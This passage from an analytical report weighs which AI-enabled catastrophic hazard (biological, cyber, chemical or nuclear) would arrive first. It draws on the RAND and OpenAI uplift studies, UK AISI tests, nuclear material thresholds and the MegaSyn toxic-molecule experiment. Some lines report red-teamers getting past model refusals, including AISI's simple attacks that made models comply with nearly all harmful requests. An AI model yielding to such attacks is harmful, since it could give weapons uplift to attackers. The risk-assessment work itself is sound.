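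A few days later, Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments there said they were "especially concerned" about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They did not rank the two, so the declaration is not evidence for either side of the argument about which hazard would arrive first.

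OpenAI also did not say which hazard would arrive first. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, set out four categories to track: cyber, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The order was probably not a ranking, since an earlier statement by OpenAI's Aleksander Madry had listed persuasion first. A sample scorecard in the document rated cyber and CBRN "low" and the other two categories "medium", but OpenAI labelled these ratings as illustrations, so they are not test results.

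OpenAI's reasons for its danger levels are more useful than the order of its list. It wanted drastic action if a model let people with only basic training create CBRN threats, "especially for biological and chemical risks as their material requirements are not as onerous". The same reasoning puts nuclear weapons last. OpenAI warned that a new biological agent could kill millions of people and that existing defences such as vaccines would be weak against it. It also thought that a model able to break into any software could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial systems. *Preparedness Framework v2* later listed biology and chemistry ahead of cyber.

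Of these five documents, only Anthropic's policy explicitly put biology first. The American Order leaned towards biology, OpenAI and the Bletchley governments did not say which hazard would come first, and the British assessment put digital risks first.

### Gravest or soonest

Anthropic and the UK government studied much the same technology within weeks of each other. They disagreed less than their rankings suggest, because they were forecasting different periods. The UK government's forecast covered the "next 18 months", from October 2023 to April 2025, while Amodei's began in July 2025. Both forecasts could have been right if digital harm was the greater danger until April 2025 and biology overtook it soon afterwards.

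Anthropic's policy and the British assessment also covered different harms. Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary fraud almost never meets that standard, however common it is, because each case is small and most criminals could have managed without a model. The British assessment included such cases, so its judgement that digital risks would have the highest impact is compatible with the view that a pandemic would be far worse than any single cyber attack.

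Predicting that cyber would come first also meant something different in 2023 than it would three years later. The British officials thought AI was "unlikely" (a 25 to 35% probability on their scale) to automate hacking fully by 2025. They also thought criminals were less likely to succeed in using it to create new kinds of malware. They mostly expected more of what criminals already did, such as phishing emails written faster and aimed better. This was a safer prediction than Amodei's, partly because it required little change.

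One factual disagreement was over how much the need for physical supplies would hold attackers back. The British officials expected it to be a real obstacle, while Soice and colleagues argued that the ordinary market for laboratory supplies and services had already made it much smaller. Neither side offered a public test. The students at MIT never tried to obtain anything, and the British assessment drew partly on intelligence, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. A reader in 2023 had little evidence beyond the historical record, which supported the British view for groups like Aum but didn't cover groups with a capable AI assistant.

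People who agreed on all of this could also rank the domains differently, because the hazard that arrives first may not be the one to prepare for first. Amodei mixed the two considerations when he told the senators that the risks of the next two to three years had "an alarming combination of imminence and severity". Someone who expected cyber attacks to do the earliest damage could reasonably have prepared for biological threats first, since universal DNA screening would take years to set up and a pandemic leaves little chance to learn from a first mistake.

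## 2024, when the first controlled tests were run

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment with a control group that worked without chatbots, which the MIT classroom exercise had lacked. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a language model, although participants with the model tended to score higher in OpenAI's main results. Both studies graded written work, so they tested only part of Amodei's forecast.

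### RAND's attack-planning study

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked researchers to play attackers in four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario, making 12 teams in all. One team per scenario had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

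Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product. This lowers the score of a plan that is weak on either measure, since good logistics can't make up for unworkable biology. A plan that scored 3 on both got 3.0, while one that scored 5 and 1 got 2.2.

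Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans from teams with a model scored 3.30. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan scored close to 7, where the "satisfactory" range began.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether the team had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The third team was skilled at getting round models' refusals and scored highest, at 5.24. It seems to have succeeded mostly by carefully reading scientific papers. Its plan also did not go through the panel discussion, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

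The result also depends on the models' safeguards. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but some of its users said they had to check its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test a model without safeguards, which might have helped users more.

### OpenAI's study of 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with more people and much shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet, with 25 people in each of the four arms. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each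 stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that the answers would not combine into instructions for any one weapon.

Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it contained the key steps) and completeness (whether it contained the necessary detail).

| Group | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
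|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI found no clear benefit on its other three measures, which were originality, time taken and how difficult people found the tasks. Some of the gain in completeness may come from chatbots' long answers, since people who search the web don't write down everything they find.

The study can't show whether a model without safeguards would help experts or novices more. In the table, GPT-4 seems to have helped experts more, which would weaken a forecast about novices, but the two groups used different versions. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the novices, who were students, had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended.

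None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. Five measures, five tasks and two groups, for example, would give 50 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, two or three of those tests would be expected to give false positives even if there were no real effects. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 50 results would have to be significant at the 0.1% level. OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only accuracy.

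OpenAI also questioned whether this was the right standard for a warning system. Corrections of this kind reduce false alarms, but missing a real danger may be the worse mistake. That is a good reason to choose one main measure before a study begins, but a weaker reason to drop the correction afterwards, when the researchers already know which measure looks best.

### What the null results could rule out

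A non-significant result from a small study is compatible with a wide range of effects. The scores that Mouton and colleagues published for each team give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model that runs from a loss of about 1.25 points to a gain of about 0.8. These models are therefore unlikely to have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to much above 4.3, which would still have been poor. But the study was too small to distinguish a gain of half a point from no gain. Mouton and colleagues thought their sample could detect a change of about 1 point, but the team scores imply that a study of that size would miss a true change of 1 point about half the time.

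OpenAI's study could also detect only large effects. With 25 people in each arm and a single comparison, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations, which would put the average person with GPT-4 ahead of roughly three-quarters of the people without it. With a correction for 50 comparisons, the gain would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, which would put that person ahead of nearly nine in ten.

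Both teams described their findings more strongly than this evidence allows. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both conclusions might be overstated and pointed out that RAND had tested only the ability to produce a plan. "At most" is also hard to defend because the measured gain of 0.88 was inconclusive, and the true gain could easily have been larger.

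Neither scale measures the chance that an attack succeeds, so even a precise estimate would not have shown how much more dangerous anyone had become. A gain of 1 point could also matter far more near the top of a scale than near the bottom. OpenAI tried treating 8 out of 10 as a threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences weren't statistically significant either, and OpenAI said nobody yet knew what level of access to information would be dangerous.

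The biggest gap in both studies is that nobody did any laboratory work. A model that can't improve a plan could still help with the harder job of carrying it out. It may add little to a plan because the internet already supplies most of what a planner needs. But it could be very useful to someone whose experiment has just failed, because a search engine can't look at that person's notes and suggest what went wrong.

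### The tacit-knowledge objection and the reply

Many sceptics had expected a null result, because they thought that what would-be attackers lacked was practical skill. Mouton and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

OpenAI's study gave this objection some support. Its researchers found more dangerous biological information online than they had expected, yet bioterrorism remained rare. They inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access and expertise than information. Mouton and colleagues make a similar point with the Global Terrorism Database, in which 36 of 209,706 attacks over about 50 years used biological weapons. But biological attacks may also be rare because few people want to carry them out.

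The reply is that a model can do more than provide a protocol. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, imagines an expert who advises a novice remotely, answering questions throughout the work and exchanging pictures and video. If the expert could get a novice through the work, a model as good as the expert could do the same for anyone with access to it.

This argument depends on two claims, and researchers can test the first without AI by having human experts remotely guide novices through harmless laboratory tasks. If the novices still fail because they lack the manual skill or can't describe what they see, a model that only matches the experts won't help them either. If they succeed, researchers still need to find out whether a model can advise as well as the experts did. Karnofsky said that efforts to test the value of remote advice were under way, and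 he proposed similar tests by instant message for people with some training.

In 2024 there was little direct evidence on either claim. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that from July 2024, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory assessed how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive and growing. This addressed the dispute more directly than another planning test would have.

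A year after the planning study, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The two RAND papers differ but don't strictly contradict each other, because the planning study used models from 2023. Later laboratory trials tested the 2025 paper's argument more directly, and the UK's AISI found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

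Laboratory skill is only one kind of tacit knowledge. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, focus more on operational skill, such as knowing how to use a capability under real conditions and get past countermeasures. They argue that people still pass on this skill in conflict zones, and that open AI models can't replace it. They still expect AI to make attacks more frequent and more likely to succeed, because it gives a lone planner something like a human guide without the risk of involving another person. Aum used its sarin poorly in Tokyo, which suggests that a lack of operational skill can limit the harm from an attack even after a group has made a working weapon.

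### Biology, chemistry and cyber side by side

RAND and OpenAI had tested only biology. The first government results to cover several domains came from Britain's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. It tested publicly available models in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*, and published the results in May. AISI named five models after colours and didn't reveal which companies had made them.

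| Domain | What the models did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Answered private questions, from textbook level to ones that called for laboratory experience | People with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web for up to an hour per question | Most models did about as well as the experts |
| Chemistry | Answered private advanced questions | The same kind of experts | Most models did about as well as the experts |
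| Cyber | Tried to solve 105 puzzles by finding a string of text hidden in a computer system | The level of student that most of the puzzles were meant for | The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but few of the university ones |

In tests in spring 2024, models at first appeared to be at doctoral level in biology and chemistry but only at school level in cyber. A forecast based on those results would have predicted that cyber hazards would arrive after biological and chemical ones.

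But the tests measured different things. In biology and chemistry, the models answered questions, and AISI acknowledged that these tests focused on retrieving knowledge. In cyber, they had to write code and run commands to reach a goal that a computer could check. Models at the time were much better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks. On general computer work, the two best models completed 20 to 40% of tasks that would take a skilled engineer less than an hour, and none of the long tasks, which could take a person more than four hours. The models might have done just as badly on a biology test that required a finished piece of work. AISI planned to develop tasks of that kind for chemistry and biology.

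The expert comparison was also rough, because only three people provided the baseline in advanced chemistry and only two in basic biology. Still, the models seemed to know about as much chemistry as biology, so these scores gave no reason to expect biology first. The case for ranking biology higher still depended on contagion and on how much of an attacker's problem could be solved with advice.

The refusals that frustrated RAND's teams in 2023 did not stop AISI's specialists, who used simple attacks on four of the models. Within five attempts, each model complied with almost every harmful request. The attacks probably did not make the answers worse, since they had little effect on accuracy when AISI tried them on harmless questions about similar subjects. RAND's result may therefore apply more to ordinary users than to people who know how to get round a refusal.

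The gap between cyber and the other domains did not last. AISI later reported that models' success rate on its apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025.

In its September 2024 safety report on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI rated the model medium risk for CBRN and low for cybersecurity, the same order as in AISI's first tests. OpenAI gave the medium rating because o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It didn't think o1 could enable novices to make one, because they would still lack laboratory skills. The ratings don't show which domain is more dangerous, because OpenAI defined them differently for each domain, as it did its later thresholds.

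### Karnofsky's tripwires

By the end of 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published lists of dangerous capabilities to watch for, but had explained little about how they chose them. Karnofsky tried to set out the reasoning. He proposed that a capability should count as a tripwire if it met five criteria:

- There is a plausible account of how the capability would put society at risk.
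- Reducing the risk could require protections that are difficult or slow to put in place.
- Without them, the possible damage is very high. He looked for a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of the hardest test that anyone could practically run.
- The capability might emerge "relatively soon".

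He gave no dates for the last criterion, "relatively soon". He mostly limited the list to things that some humans could already do and that a remote worker could do through a computer. He also left out some capabilities when another on the list would serve as an early warning. The criterion therefore excluded distant possibilities but did not rank the ones that remained.

The list had six capabilities. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on making and releasing one, and helping a modestly funded state programme develop much more damaging ones. Two concerned cyber operations: raising a modest state programme to the level of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the work of finding or exploiting valuable software flaws. The other two were making mass persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

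Karnofsky said the case for very high damage was probably weaker for both cyber capabilities than for some of the other risks. He thought a chemical or biological weapon could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage, while a large number of new software flaws might plausibly cost tens of billions a year.

Karnofsky grouped chemical weapons with biological ones and gave both a damage estimate in the trillions of dollars, which he based on Covid-19. A chemical weapon can't spread as the virus did, so the case for including chemistry on his list is weaker than that estimate suggests. A chemical attack could still meet his lower standard of $10 billion. Nuclear weapons are not on the list because Karnofsky was concerned with weapons that someone could make without particularly hard-to-obtain materials.

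## Nuclear weapons and the limit set by fissile material

If Karnofsky was right to leave nuclear weapons off his list, someone could know everything needed to build a bomb and still be unable to build one. A secret American experiment in the 1960s came closest to testing this idea.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, US officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of additional states would build nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a group that publishes declassified documents, provides the surviving records, though government reviewers censored them heavily.

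David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None of them knew much about nuclear weapons. They relied on published books, articles and reports, which Selden remembered finding by searching the library one subject at a time. They could also ask for unclassified computing help. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

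The experiment lasted three years instead of the one Livermore had expected, and the design took about three person-years of work. After the physicists' final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes a review by F.S. Eby and L.S. Germain, who got different numbers from their own calculations and thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the summary report doesn't imply that anyone except the young physicists expected the design to work as planned. The question can't be settled from the public record because some passages are censored.

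The experiment suggests only that a few able people with a good library could get far enough to worry a government, even if their design had flaws. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank pointed out that the participants were unusually able, and put them in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had an advantage over the scientists of the Second World War, because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later research.

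Nobody built the device, so the experiment provides little evidence about the practical skill needed to build one. Frank thought that stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. AI might help with that understanding, shortening the three years of design work and letting weaker physicists attempt it.

But design was a small part of the job. An appendix to the experiment's report estimated that to make the plutonium, a country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus another $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. If "several hundred" means 300, the whole design effort equals about 1% of the labour needed to run those plants for one year. An AI model that did all the design work for free would barely reduce the total cost.

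Kennedy's prediction was also much too high, even though the scientific literature kept growing. Treaties, alliances and politics partly explain why so few states have nuclear weapons, so the small number is not clear evidence that a lack of fissile material stopped the others. It does suggest that published knowledge alone was not enough.

### How much material a weapon takes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors use a measure called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up at least 20% of such uranium.

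These figures are planning values for inspectors, though people often misread them as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary, according to Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it probably could not afford. US rules on guarding material are stricter still, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's top category starting at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 of uranium-235 (*Safeguard Categories of SNM*).

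Even the smallest of these amounts is very hard to produce. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, which a producer has to separate from another isotope that behaves almost identically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls this enrichment process the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Reactors produce plutonium, which then has to be extracted from the used fuel.

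Even a private group rich enough to produce plutonium would almost certainly need a state's protection. Adjusted for inflation, the $60 million plutonium complex would have cost about $270 million in 1995, roughly a quarter of the assets that the Japanese government attributed to Aum. The cult could have paid for it on paper, but it would also have had to buy large amounts of uranium, build a reactor and employ several hundred people for years without any government stopping it. A state can do this on its own territory, though inspectors may notice.

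The alternative is to steal the material or buy it from a thief, which requires a security failure at a site that holds it. From 1993 to 2019, states reported 3,686 incidents to the IAEA in which nuclear or other radioactive material was out of proper control. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* says that 12 of the trafficking cases involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, or about one case every two years. The count shows that security sometimes fails, but it gives no amounts and can't include thefts that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to judge how close anyone came to a weapon.

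Selden thought that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis made a similar case in 2006 with a thought experiment in which a group built a bomb for about $5.4 million, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Their total included the price of the uranium, so they assumed that the group could find a seller. Aum had contacts in Russia and far more money than that, but it never obtained uranium for a bomb.

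### Al-Qaeda's sketch

Al-Qaeda received advice on building a nuclear bomb but almost certainly had no fissile material. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Osama bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood in Afghanistan. Pakistan had dismissed Mahmood, a nuclear scientist, from its nuclear programme in 1999 because of his militant views. He showed bin Laden a sketch of how to build a nuclear bomb, and bin Laden claimed to have the fissile material for one. Peter Bergen, a journalist who has written about al-Qaeda for decades, concludes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the claim was almost certainly false and that the group had very likely bought radioactive waste.

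That November bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". No such weapon ever appeared.

An AI model might have given bin Laden much more detail than a sketch, and he might have learned from it that the waste was useless for a nuclear explosion, but neither would have brought him any closer to a bomb.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks because al-Qaeda hardly tried. The group allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons, and Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its leader, reportedly called the project "wasted time and effort". A richer and more patient group might have got further. But al-Qaeda may have spent so little because the obstacle was obvious. Sandbrink worried that AI would tempt more people to attempt biological weapons by making laboratory work seem manageable.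 That is less of a worry for nuclear weapons, because plutonium would still look hard to get whatever a chatbot said.

### From tracked risk to research topic

At first, developers and governments still treated nuclear weapons as one of the risks to test for. OpenAI tracked them as part of CBRN in its 2023 framework, and Anthropic planned work with nuclear experts. President Biden's executive order required the Energy Department to develop tools to test whether AI models could produce outputs that posed nuclear threats, as Convergence Analysis notes.

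A company can't easily do this testing alone, because judging whether a model's answer is correct and dangerous often requires secret information that private testers may not be allowed to see. Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear warheads. Government experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

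After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as harmless or worrying. In a test on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

The classifier's perfect score on harmless prompts is only limited evidence that it will raise few false alarms in real use. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If there were about 300, the published percentages imply that only around 80 were harmless, and a classifier with no errors in 80 attempts could still have a true error rate of almost 4%. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are overwhelmingly harmless. Suppose that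 10 in every 100,000 were dangerous. Even a 1% error rate would then produce about 1,000 false alarms for every nine or ten real cases. Anthropic did find false alarms once the classifier was running, including some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A further step, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these as harmless.

Anthropic's account includes figures for the classifier but not for how much the models could have helped a weapons designer. Outsiders can compare models with virologists or test them on a simulated network, but no comparable public result exists for nuclear weapons. The case for ranking nuclear weapons last rests on the limit set by fissile material, and the tests don't affect it.

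In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed nuclear and radiological threats from a tracked category to a "research category", so OpenAI still studies the risk but sets no High or Critical threshold for it. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible route to severe harm, the capability can be measured, the harm would be on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, nobody could achieve the outcome with the tools of 2021, and the outcome would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

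OpenAI says that research categories in general fall short of these criteria, some because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. A nuclear explosion would be severe and immediate. The difficulty seems more likely to be measurement, because OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards for this category in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". AI help with nuclear weapons may also fail the novelty criterion, since three physicists produced a design from a library in the 1960s. Either way, the change does not mean that OpenAI thought a nuclear attack would be less harmful than a biological one.

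By July 2026 the main companies had shifted their attention away from nuclear weapons. Anterola and colleagues name cyber, biology and automated AI research as the three categories those companies track. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold still includes nuclear weapons in its name, but developers have no agreed test for when a model has become dangerous in this domain.

### Objections to last place

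State programmes are the most serious objection to treating fissile material as the limit, because a state may be able to make the material. Knowledge matters more for a government that already runs enrichment plants or suitable reactors, since it has passed the barrier that stopped Aum and al-Qaeda. OpenAI's research category covers this case by including models that significantly speed up a nuclear programme while it stays undetected.

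Faster design would probably help a state less than it seems, because a state can design a weapon while it builds the plants. Quicker design brings the weapon forward only if the design would otherwise have been finished last. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else built and tested could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, so AI could save little time at that stage. AI could matter more if it helped engineers with enrichment or helped officials hide the work from inspectors. But few states want a weapon, and those that do have their own experts. An AI-assisted bomb would most likely come from one of these states, but AI would probably only make it arrive somewhat sooner.

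**Radiological devices** spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so they need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and the materials they do need are much easier to find. The IAEA had counted 4,626 incidents involving radioactive material by the end of 2025, and Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) links 359 of them to likely trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear Engineering International reports 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material over the same period. About 400 of those took place during transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59% of the transport cases.

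Bin Laden's radioactive waste would have been of some use for a radiological device. If an attacker contaminated part of a city, the cost could perhaps exceed the billion-dollar threshold in the Californian law. But the harm would be confined to where the material landed and would be far smaller than that of a nuclear explosion. A radiological attack is more like a chemical attack than a nuclear one, so a forecast that counts it as "nuclear" will rank nuclear weapons too high.

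**Cyberattacks on nuclear facilities** don't require a new weapon. Convergence Analysis warns that an AI system trained for cyberattacks could target weapon stockpiles, nuclear power plants and other hazardous sites. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, shows that malware can reach nuclear equipment, although that attack set a nuclear programme back. This is a cyber hazard with nuclear consequences, and it depends on how quickly AI improves at breaking into well-defended systems. An intrusion could also help a thief by weakening the protection of stored fissile material, which is one of the few ways that skill with software could make the material for a bomb easier to get.

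**AI in command and control** is the objection that involves the largest possible death toll. The danger comes from states that already have nuclear weapons and let AI systems influence attack detection, advice to commanders or launch decisions. Automation has a precedent in Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union developed in 1985. Once activated, it would launch a strike on the United States if it lost contact with the Kremlin and detected radiation in Moscow. An AI system that misread a warning, or left leaders less time to check one, could contribute to a nuclear war without a malicious user or any new fissile material.

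The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, treats AI's effect on nuclear stability as one of its main concerns. It recommends independent review and human-factors testing for systems close to nuclear weapons. One reader of Convergence Analysis's review doubted that human-level AI would be very useful to a weapons programme, but thought it much more realistic that someone would put an AI in charge of a reactor or a nuclear weapon.

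The evidence about fissile material doesn't bear on this last danger, because the weapons already exist. The danger also calls for different precautions from an AI-assisted bomb, since a chatbot's refusals can't stop a government from automating its own warning systems. The last-place ranking therefore applies only to a bomb that someone builds with a model's help. Forecasting when AI will first play a part in any nuclear catastrophe also requires an estimate of how governments will use AI in their existing arsenals, which tests of a model's nuclear knowledge can't provide.

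## The case for and against chemical weapons coming first

A shortage of fissile material holds back a would-be nuclear attacker, however good the advice. Chemical weapons have no single barrier like that, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo has already shown that a private group can kill people with a nerve agent. Even so, few forecasts put chemical weapons first.

The argument for putting chemical weapons first is that chemistry is easier to learn from text than biology. A reaction with the same ingredients under the same conditions gives much the same result each time, and chemists have published their methods for well over a century. Biologists work with living material, which can die, change or turn out to be the wrong strain, as Aum's did. A model might therefore give good enough advice in chemistry before it could in biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds that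 both novices and highly skilled people could misuse chemical knowledge without extensive laboratory infrastructure.

But if a library already holds most of what an attacker needs to know, AI has less to add. This is why perfect advice raised chemistry's chance of success only fivefold in the two-factor model, although chemistry started with the highest chance. The first deadly attack by someone who used AI could well be chemical, and AI might have made little difference to it. Chemistry should therefore rank lower in a forecast that counts only attacks that would have failed without AI than in one that counts any attack involving AI.

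### Urbina's 40,000 molecules

The best-known evidence predates ChatGPT. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short commentary on an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces part of that commentary. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak about how its technology might be misused, a question the company had never considered.

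The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules, and other models predict what each one would do in the body. Normally a molecule loses points for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, the researchers awarded points for it instead and steered the search towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, MegaSyn produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX and other known chemical weapons, although the researchers had not entered VX's exact structure. Many of the others were new, and the models predicted they would be more toxic than known agents.

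Nobody made any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program at all and decided not to narrow down the list, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The rediscovery of known agents suggests that the search produced meaningful results, but it doesn't show how many of the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. To use invented rates, suppose that one in 1,000 of the molecules MegaSyn considered was that toxic, and that the models correctly flagged 90% of those but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged molecules would then be as toxic as predicted, though that would still be more than 3,000 of the 40,000. Finding the real rates would require laboratory tests.

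*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, draws the narrower conclusion from the experiment that someone can easily turn a drug-design tool towards poisons, whether or not these particular molecules are poisonous. It may be harder for others, because the people who did it had built the tool themselves and had decades of experience, though they noted that similar software was freely available.

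Earlier attackers were also not held back by a lack of new molecules. Aum used a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) mocked the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons "as if we didn't already have enough of them". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has repeatedly proved impossible in practice. The cancer researcher Elana Fertig replied that getting candidate molecules quickly could still speed up the work.

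A new molecule would be most useful to a state or a highly skilled group that wanted to get around existing controls. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), say that most of MegaSyn's new compounds and their key ingredients were not on any government watch list. They overstate the risk in saying that such systems could generate "thousands of novel chemical weapons", because the systems generate only designs for molecules. The experiment is a reason to worry about AI helping experts, but it has little bearing on whether a novice could make a familiar poison.

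### Chemistry agents and automated laboratories

MegaSyn proposed molecules, which chemists would then have to make. In 2023 researchers began connecting language models to tools that could help with later steps. Sandbrink cites two examples from that spring. Bran, Cox and colleagues built ChemCrow, a language model with access to chemistry software. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes described agents that could split a research task into parts, use specialised programs and instruct laboratory robots. Sandbrink thought such agents might eventually let a few people do work that had once required a large team, and large teams are hard to keep secret. Both demonstrations were in chemistry, but he used them to forecast risks in biology.

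The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024. It then set up a working group, which started in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals.

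The report pays particular attention to automated laboratories. "Cloud" laboratories run experiments for remote customers, and a RAND study found 15 organisations offering this service. In "self-driving" laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment. The OPCW's experts warn that a user could in principle order a complex molecule without handling any ingredients or equipment. Inspectors who look for suspicious purchases would then see only part of what was happening.

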